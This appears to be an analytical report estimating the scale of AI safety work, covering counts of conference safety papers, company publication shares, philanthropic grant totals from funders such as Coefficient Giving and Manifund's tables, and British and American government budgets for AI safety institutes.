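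The table's 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, while its 2025 figures also include NeurIPS. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for the other two conferences. If safety had the same share at all three, ICLR and ICML had about 420 safety papers in 2025, compared with 999 in 2026. On that assumption, the number at those two conferences more than doubled in a year, although the table's totals rose by only a third.

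The match between the two counts is weaker confirmation than it looks, since both used DeepSeek models and sorted safety papers into nearly the same subfields. Silva and Oduro did rerun samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was a real aim of the paper or a side note. Most papers passed this test, so two models that guessed at random, but passed papers at those rates, would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

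κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.46 is moderate. One of the researchers labelled the disputed papers by hand and chose the same label as the original model for 96 of 131.

Comparing subfields shows where the borders are unclear. In the table below, the conference count covers three venues up to 2026, and Silva and Oduro's count covers ten up to 2025.

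| Subfield | Conference count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform people) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
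| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the damage a disloyal model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together account for 584 papers in the conference count and 549 in Silva and Oduro's. The conference count splits them almost evenly, but Silva and Oduro count more than three red-teaming papers for each one on robustness. The larger subfields are therefore probably real, but the exact size of any one of them is unreliable.

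The topics that dominate public debate are rare in both counts. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together make up 1.3 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count and 4.3 per cent in the conference count. About a fifth of the safety papers in the conference count are on alignment training, which also makes commercial chatbots more useful.

Silva and Oduro took their narrow definition of safety from AI companies' safety policies in order to criticise it. Only 8 of their 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They blame this on the definition, which classes such harms as ethics. Counting ethics papers as safety work would double the 2025 share to about 12 per cent.

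### Most of the growth comes from outside the field's own organisations

The conference count also checked for ties to the organised safety field. Software searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. Thanking a funder on the list was enough to count as a tie, but only about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had one.

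In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16 per cent. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, since a single paper moves the share by 11 points. Across all years before 2026, about 450 of roughly 1,350 papers had a tie, or a third, so the share has roughly halved. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the ties, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 per cent.

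MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is probably too high, because the classifier more readily counted non-companies as leading a paper. If every paper with an author from the organization is counted, the companies are well ahead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Among philanthropic funders, 120 papers acknowledged Coefficient Giving and 10 acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most.

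Headcounts that start from a list of organisations, as McAleese's does, may miss many people working on safety. In 2026, 804 safety papers had no known tie to any listed group. If each took between six months and a year of full-time work, shared among all its authors, they would represent 400 to 800 FTEs, compared with 604 on McAleese's technical roster. The time per paper is a guess. Adding 800 people to the full roster of about 1,100 would lower the field's neglectedness score by about half a point on the 80,000 Hours scale. The true effort could be larger, since the conferences reject 70 to 80 per cent of submissions and the count leaves those out.

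Growth rates differ even more between paper counts and rosters. Safety papers at the three conferences grew about 2.5-fold each year between 2022 and 2025, while the technical workforce on the rosters grew by perhaps 20 to 40 per cent a year. Rosters miss university groups that switch from image recognition to language-model jailbreaks, because they never listed those groups.

These people should not all be added to the headcount. Many may not think of themselves as working on AI risk, so a count by purpose, like Hilton's, would leave most of them out. They may also write one paper on safety and then move on. Academics need conference papers for their careers, whereas a safety nonprofit can just post its results online, so conference data make the dedicated field look smaller than it is. This probably affects the level more than the trend, unless dedicated groups have become less interested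 in conferences since 2019.

### Georgetown's estimate and the "1 to 3 per cent"

Before these counts, the most quoted estimate of safety's share of AI research was 2 per cent, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over each period, but ETO put their share at about 2 per cent both times because the rest of AI research was growing too.

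ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) extended the data to 2024 without giving a new share for safety. ETO's country tables allow an estimate. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and gives that as 21 per cent of the world total, which makes the total about 56,000. ETO also lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, 25 per cent of the total, so there were about 1.84 million AI articles in all:

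56,000 / 1,840,000 ≈ 3 per cent

Because the tables are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 3.2 per cent. The rise from 2 to 3 per cent may be partly real, but ETO also improved its database between the releases. The American figures are another reason for caution about the rise. Semafor, which saw the first results early, reported in 2024 that 5 per cent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, while the current tables give 4.5 per cent for 2019 to 2024.

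The same calculation gives 3.9 per cent for Germany, 3.2 per cent for Britain, 1.5 per cent for China and 1.2 per cent for India. China's figure is harder to interpret because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Among companies, safety made up about 9 per cent of IBM's AI articles, 7 per cent of Microsoft's and 3 per cent of Alibaba's.

ETO's definition is much broader than the one used for the conference count. It includes any research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, so work on bias, noisy data and explanations counts, but most work on privacy and public policy doesn't. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote rules, mostly based on keywords, to reproduce those labels. They kept a rule only if at least 74 per cent of the articles it selected were about safety, and used the remaining rules to train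 the classifier that sorted the other articles.

As expected, ETO's broader definition of safety gives a higher share over the same years: 3 per cent from 2019 to 2024, compared with 1.9 per cent at the three conferences, which accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566. The 8 per cent figure is much higher because it covers only 2026. ETO's total also includes much applied work that would rarely appear at these conferences, such as nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, more than three times as many as on safety.

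Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, gave the figure its widest audience. Their paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, put safety at "an estimated 1-3%" of AI publications and used this to argue for much more spending on it. They cited ETO's data and Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. (Acharya is also an author of the *Science* paper.)

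Toner and Acharya grouped papers that cite one another into clusters, looked for clusters where at least 5 per cent of papers used safety keywords, and then read samples by hand. They kept eight of the 42 candidates. These eight contained 15,197 papers, nearly a third of them in one cluster on adversarial robustness. They called the work exploratory and said the clusters included irrelevant papers and missed relevant ones.

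So broad safety research made up roughly 1 to 3 per cent of all AI research up to about 2022. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave a similar figure, about 2 per cent, for the top machine-learning venues. That is slightly above the conference count's 1.0 per cent for 2022 and 1.5 per cent for 2023, which a looser test of "safety-relevant" could explain. The 2 per cent figure is now badly out of date for those venues but still looks about right for AI research as a whole.

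### What the companies publish

Papers might also show how much AI companies care about safety, since the companies disclose little about their staff. In January, Finke (2026) tried this in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Gemini, a language model, estimated from each title alone how likely the item was to be about safety, and Finke counted those above 50% as safety. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share changed over time.

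The share of published research about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke concluded that this reputation came mostly from Anthropic's work around 2023, but he said the share might have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more.

The companies' items are too different to compare. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can move a year's share by 17 points. Anthropic has about 17 items a year and Google DeepMind nearly 80. A post on a company's front page is an announcement, while an entry in a paper index may be only a conference submission. Finke also thought OpenAI set a higher bar for front-page posts than Anthropic did. The 90 per cent intervals around the companies' curves overlapped or nearly did.

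Readers pointed out that Finke's study had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts much of its safety research, so the fall at Anthropic may only mean that the work had moved there. Finke agreed that he would need a new version. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

That reader mainly objected that companies keep most of their work on making language models more capable private but publish much of their safety work. If a company wrote 100 internal papers on capabilities and 20 on safety, and published 10 of the first and all 20 of the second, safety would be 17 per cent of its research and 67 per cent of its publications. Finke had expected successful capabilities work to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that it rarely is. This seems to make publications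 unusable as a measure of a company's priorities, and a better classifier wouldn't help.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) found a higher share of safety papers in company research than in academic research, which fits that objection. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them (12.5 per cent) as "safety and reliability". The published totals add up only if the safety papers are counted separately from the other papers, and on that basis the shares are about 15 per cent for the companies and 12 per cent for the universities. These shares are higher than most other estimates partly because they cover only generative AI and only institutions that do a lot of safety work.

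It is hard even to count companies' safety papers accurately. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A reader then pointed out papers it had missed, mostly because their titles contained none of the listed keywords and the companies' websites didn't link to them.

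### Papers as a measure of effort

Counting only accepted conference papers leaves out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts. The team behind the conference count says a large part of safety research appears only in those forms. Classifying papers by title and abstract also causes errors. "Alignment" can mean making a model follow human intentions or lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. The meaning is often unclear from the title but usually clear from the abstract.

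The keyword method also has trouble separating safety papers from ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, and called it purely about safety only if the score was exactly 1. A single ethics keyword such as "fairness" would therefore move a paper from safety into the mixed group.

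Every count gives each paper the same weight, whether it took a student three months or a large team two years. Strauss and colleagues corrected for shared authorship by crediting each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This cut their totals by about two fifths, but it doesn't account for the hours spent on each paper.

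Citations give some idea of a paper's influence. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article 16. But researchers may cite a paper because it provides a convenient benchmark for chatbots, which has little to do with whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. The team behind the conference count considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk, but concluded that language models were bad at it and that people sometimes disagreed with one another. Someone who compiled a list of AI companies' safety papers from 2023 and 2024 planned to have safety researchers rate each one's quality, but gave up, mainly because finding enough raters looked too hard.

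## How much do philanthropic funders spend on AI safety?

Philanthropic funders committed roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025, and will probably commit between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026. In 2015 the whole field had about $3 million in funding. Grants are easier to trace than safety work inside companies, because many funders publish lists of what they fund. But the lists are incomplete, and much of the 2026 figure is a forecast.

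### From $1.75 million to $111 million

Sebastian Farquhar made an early estimate of AI safety spending in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from very advanced AI, counting only part of the budget of any that also did other work. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 almost all the money went to two groups, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an AI safety programme.

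These totals aren't purely philanthropic, because Farquhar counted safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, at roughly $300,000 each including overheads and computing. He warned that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his figures, whether or not the work improved. He also tried to count money when the work happened. For one large set of grants from 2015, he assumed the recipients spent 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. Most later estimates count a grant in full in the year the funder makes it.

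McAleese later quoted Farquhar's 2017 total as about $9 million. The difference from Farquhar's own figure may come from his $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he used only when he broke his totals down by type of work.

80,000 Hours estimated, mainly from Open Philanthropy's grants database, that effective altruists gave about $40 million to AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million.

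McAleese, who also made the staff rosters, extended the series to 2024 by adding up the main funders' grants. The estimate covers research to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, but not work on fairness, privacy, jobs or disinformation.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
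| US National Science Foundation | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** |

Without the government agency and OpenAI's own programme, the total is about $91 million. McAleese counted only part of what some funders gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made $19.9 million in grants that year, and McAleese classed two thirds of that as AI safety. The share was three quarters for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects.

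Estimated philanthropic spending on AI safety grew from $40 million in 2019 to $111 million in 2024, or about 23 per cent a year, if the two figures are comparable at all. The 2025 total is five times the 2024 total.

### Manifund's table for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the most complete list of current funders. The table below gives its figures in millions of dollars and the basis for each 2026 entry. The totals are approximate because they add up rough numbers.

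| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in old hiring material |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its upper limit for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | Its target for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
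| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for one grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months' grants, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | 10 | A share of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months' grants, scaled up |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1 | 4 | Manifund's estimate |
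| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Several of these organisations distribute other people's money. Longview advises wealthy donors, Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen such donors, and Lightcone Commons runs rounds in which part-time evaluators advise a group of funders on which grants to make.

### Checking the large figures

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two of the funder's public grant lists, $324 million for a fund devoted to AI and $85 million for one that covers global catastrophic risks more widely. In its September post, Coefficient Giving gave a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mostly training and other support for people entering the field). It expected to commit over $1 billion to the same work in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all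 of 2025.

Outsiders can't yet verify this grant by grant. The two public lists show only $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient committed in that one month. They leave out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Totals for past years can also change. The wider fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September, apparently because Coefficient had redated or reclassified some grants.

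The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, so only part of the money may fit a narrow definition of AI safety.

Longview's figure shows the risk of extrapolating from part of a year. A summer edition of Manifund's table listed $350 million for 2026. Manifund got this figure by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will resemble the first, which is unsafe for an adviser whose total can depend on a few very large gifts. Manifund later switched to $200 million, a target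 from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to $100m", but that also covers animal welfare and projects on reason and democracy. Astralis said in August that it had "mobilized" over $60 million in 2026 and would reach about $100 million by December. It aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so the 2026 figure may include money raised but not yet given out.

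The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the best-documented figure. In its main round, it recommended 115 grants totaling $63.1 million and named the recipients. The total was more than twice the high end of its forecast of $14 million to $28 million.

Forecasts have also been too high. Before the 2024 data came out, a reader of McAleese's overview predicted a combined $132 million from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese later counted $86 million for the same funders, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund in place of Tallinn. The largest proportional error was for the Future of Life Institute, which had received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million in 2021. The reader assumed it would give away about $30 million of this a year, but McAleese estimated $5 million for 2024, and the institute's own list for 2025 comes to $7.1 million.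 The institute also runs its own campaigns, which grant totals don't include, but a large endowment is still a poor guide to a year's grants.

In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers might spend their time helping to start new organisations. But six months later, its AI giving was on course to nearly triple.

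### How much of the rise is new money?

Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that its giving roughly doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, using one definition for both years. Comparing McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 with Manifund's $409 million for 2025 gives a misleading increase of more than sixfold.

The difference between the two outside counts, $345 million, breaks down like this:

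| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| McAleese's figure for 2024 | 63.6 |
| Coefficient's wider count of the same year | + 104.4 |
| Growth from 2024 to 2025 on Coefficient's count | + 183 |
| Extra grants in Manifund's count for 2025 | + 58 |
| Manifund's figure for 2025 | 409 |

A little over half of the apparent rise (183 of 345) is therefore growth, and the rest comes from broader counting. The split is approximate because some of the $58 million may also be growth in areas that Coefficient's figure leaves out.

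McAleese's figure was probably low for two reasons. It relied on public grant records in January 2025, and Coefficient Giving often adds grants to its lists months after making them. McAleese's definition also centred on research, while Coefficient's includes security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient's technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024, less than McAleese's total, and $157 million in 2025. Coefficient credits much of the increase to a public call for research proposals and a quicker approval process.

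The growth is in commitments, and payments lag behind them. Redwood Research's latest grant, more than $70 million, covers two years, and Epoch AI's renewal covers three. Suppose that the average grant pays half its money in the year Coefficient makes it and half in the next:

payments in a year = ½ × (this year's commitments) + ½ × (last year's commitments)

If half of each year's commitments are spent that year and half the next, spending was about $260 million in 2025 (½ × 351 + ½ × 168), against commitments of $351 million. For 2026 the figure is about $675 million (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 351), against commitments of $1 billion. The even split is only an assumption, but spending will lag well behind commitments under any realistic schedule while commitments are growing this fast. AI safety organisations therefore had perhaps $300 million less to spend in 2026 than the total committed that year.

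### Money in two rows, or in the wrong one

Regranting can make a total too high. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, to use over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. If some of Coefficient's money pays for those grants, it appears in the table twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, is sending most of its last $2.8 million for existing applicants through Lightcone Commons, which has its own row, so that money could also be counted twice.

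The AI Safety Fund received just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Adding the fund's grants to each backer's own total would count that money twice.

Manifund thinks such double counting doesn't much change the overall picture, which seems right for the smaller funders. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together account for $23 million of the 2026 total. Even if all of it came from other funders in the table, removing it would lower the total by only about 1 per cent. Longview's $200 million matters more. McAleese left Longview out of the 2024 count partly because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Nobody has published how much of the $200 million might be counted twice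 in this way.

The table also overstates AI safety spending by including money for other causes. Manifund counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole total, which is $64 million for 2026, but applying McAleese's two-thirds share would reduce that to about $42 million. Coefficient's biosecurity programme has committed more than $150 million so far in 2026. This is separate from Coefficient's $1 billion for AI, so an estimate covering all "catastrophic risks" would be larger.

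Coefficient has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and this money could be counted under the wrong heading. By default, Coefficient donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. The foundation says Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. Depending on how Coefficient records it, one investment could appear as AI safety spending, a gift to global health, or both.

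Other omissions make the table understate spending. Some grants are private. Manifund leaves out the Future of Life Institute's grants and the $250 million worth of computing that the chipmaker NVIDIA promised over five years for safety and security research in Britain. It also gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

In August Manifund also launched Trace, a database that by November covered $3.5 billion of grants made since 2007 by more than 800 funders. It combines funders' websites, tax filings and older donation lists. Manifund makes both Trace and the bulletin, so Trace can't serve as an independent check. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace's 2026 estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is $25 million, while the bulletin's figure is $40 million.

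A more cautious total for 2025 is about $500 million instead of $566 million, using Coefficient's own $351 million and two thirds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. For a more cautious 2026 total, the table below replaces each forecast with the lowest amount the evidence seems to support.

| Funder | Cautious 2026 figure, millions of dollars | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
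| OpenAI Foundation | 130 | Grants close to final in June |
| Longview | 60 | Same as 2025 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | Same as 2025 |
| Astralis | 60 | Mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 42 | Two thirds of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 25 | Trace's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Same as 2025 |
| Four smallest funders | 25 | Grants so far, and the low end for GTR |
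| **Total** | **1,427** | |

These are commitments. With the lag in Coefficient's payments, AI safety organisations probably received between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion in 2026.

### One funder gives most of the money

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent of Manifund's 2025 total. Its share of the 2026 total is 54 per cent if every other funder meets its forecast, and 70 per cent on the cautious figures. In McAleese's data, its share was 57 per cent in 2024, but this rises to 78 per cent if his figure of $63.6 million for Coefficient is replaced with Coefficient's own figure of $168 million. The share is probably falling slowly as new funders such as the OpenAI Foundation start to give.

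A list of thirteen funders also overstates the number of independent donors. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes. In 2025 other donors provided over $200 million of Coefficient's $1 billion, so the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, provided roughly 80 per cent. If the AI grants had the same mix of donors, the couple paid for about $327 million of them, or 58 per cent of all the money in Manifund's 2025 column. In 2026 Moskovitz also gave $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which had previously relied on Tallinn, and promised about $5 million for Lightcone's first round.

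The accuracy of the total therefore depends mainly on the figure for Coefficient. A 20 per cent error in its 2026 commitments would be $200 million, about as much as the eight smallest funders in the table expect to give in total ($202 million). An estimator with limited time should spend most of it checking Coefficient's figure and hardly any looking for another small fund.

It also makes the trend fragile, as became clear in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from a cryptocurrency exchange, granted about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt in November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. Coefficient has a much longer record and a different source of wealth, but the field could still lose half its philanthropic income if two people changed their minds.

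### Gifts from people at Anthropic

The next large change may come from Anthropic's staff and founders. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. At that valuation the company's pledge alone is worth about $75 billion. But the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety.

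Before the sale, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion a year to all causes. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, close to everything Coefficient gave it in 2025, while 5 per cent would exceed the field's expected total for 2026. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how the giving would turn out, because each donor will decide individually.

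Manifund's table has no row for these gifts, and adding one could cause a new double count, because some of the money will probably arrive through organisations already in the table. Coefficient and Longview both advise large donors, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives.

More of the field's funding would then depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked how likely those companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspected that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Tallinn also rely heavily on AI. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if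 slow progress caused the crash, but Chen also raised the possibility that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another developer. The donors would then lose much of their money while the technology kept advancing.

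## How much do governments spend on AI safety?

The British and American governments together spend roughly $90 million to $165 million a year on AI safety, depending on how much cybersecurity and measurement work is included. With a guess for other governments, the total is perhaps $150 million to $300 million. Governments are a much smaller source of money than philanthropists, who probably gave AI safety organisations $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion in 2026.

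Government spending on AI safety is hard to count, even though governments publish their budgets. Ministers often announce several years' funding as one sum and put safety in the same package as support for industry. Agencies also don't always spend their funding on time.

### British and American budgets

The largest item is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful AI models and researches their risks. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and, according to DSIT (2025), plans to give it £60 million in each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

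Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statement accompanying the 2026 spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST puts the centre's existing budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and requests $27 million.

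Britain also funds some smaller programmes. The institute's Challenge Fund offers researchers grants of up to £200,000 each, from a total of £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Sims reports that the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which works with universities and the intelligence agencies on cyber resilience, started with £8.22 million of government money.

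| Body or programme | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Testing and research |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Keeping current operations going |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra | £120 million | Announced October 2026, no period attached | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Announced October 2026, no period attached | Using AI to detect biological threats, and medical countermeasures |
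| UK cyber defence programmes | £130 million | Announced October 2026, no period attached | Using AI to find weaknesses and stop attacks |
| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | First round | Cyber resilience |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million | One programme | Research grants |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Testing, standards and promotion of American AI |
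| US CAISI, requested | $27 million | Fiscal year 2027 | The same, with more testing |
| Other AI work at NIST | About $45 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Measuring how well and how reliably AI works |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million | 2024 | Safety research grants, as McAleese counted them |

The years don't quite match. Britain's 2026/27 runs from April 2026 to March 2027, while the American fiscal year 2026 ended in September.

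Public money also funds the EU's AI Office, the AI safety institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Chinese programmes, so worldwide spending is higher than these figures show.

Governments, companies and charities all contribute to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK institute leads, so only part of it counts as public spending.

### Turning an announcement into an annual rate

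When the British government set its spending plans in June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million would go to the AI Security Institute. Anyone who compared that with the £66 million for 2025/26 would think the budget had nearly quadrupled. But the £240 million covers four years:

£240 million ÷ 4 years = £60 million a year

To convert this to dollars, one can use the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound:

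£60 million × 1.34 ≈ $80 million a year

So the budget was cut by 9 per cent, though it appeared to quadruple. It also stays at £60 million a year through 2029/30, when, with inflation at 2 per cent a year, it would buy about £57 million worth of work in 2026/27 prices.

An independent figure supports the conversion. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the American centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year.

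The extra £120 million can't be converted in the same way unless we know what period it covers. The table below shows three possibilities, each added to the planned £60 million.

| Years covered by the £120 million | Extra per year | Institute's annual budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £120 million | £180 million | $242 million |
| Three | £40 million | £100 million | $134 million |
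| Five | £24 million | £84 million | $113 million |

Three years seems most likely, because that period would run from April 2027 to the end of DSIT's existing plans. In any case, the institute can have spent very little of the new money in 2026.

### What governments announce and what they spend

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the October package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. About a sixth of that goes to the AI Security Institute. Another £295 million goes to biosecurity and cyber programmes, which mostly use AI to defend against pathogens and hackers. These programmes would limit the damage from misuse of AI but do little to make AI systems themselves safer. The package also includes £60 million to invest in British AI companies, which isn't safety spending.

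The package also includes help in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, on top of £100 million from the government. Counting the full value of the credits as public money would triple the lab's apparent public budget. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value, because the price of using a model includes a profit margin and a share of the cost of training it, and the lab may never use them all.

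In the United States, government spending can lag well behind the money available. In fiscal year 2025, Congress gave NIST $51.0 million for AI, but NIST committed only $38.2 million of it. In its submission, NIST expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, which is $14.0 million more than its new appropriation of $56.0 million. The unused $12.8 million from 2025 would cover most of that gap. An estimate based on appropriations would show growth of 10 per cent between the two years, while one based on commitments would show growth of 83 per cent.

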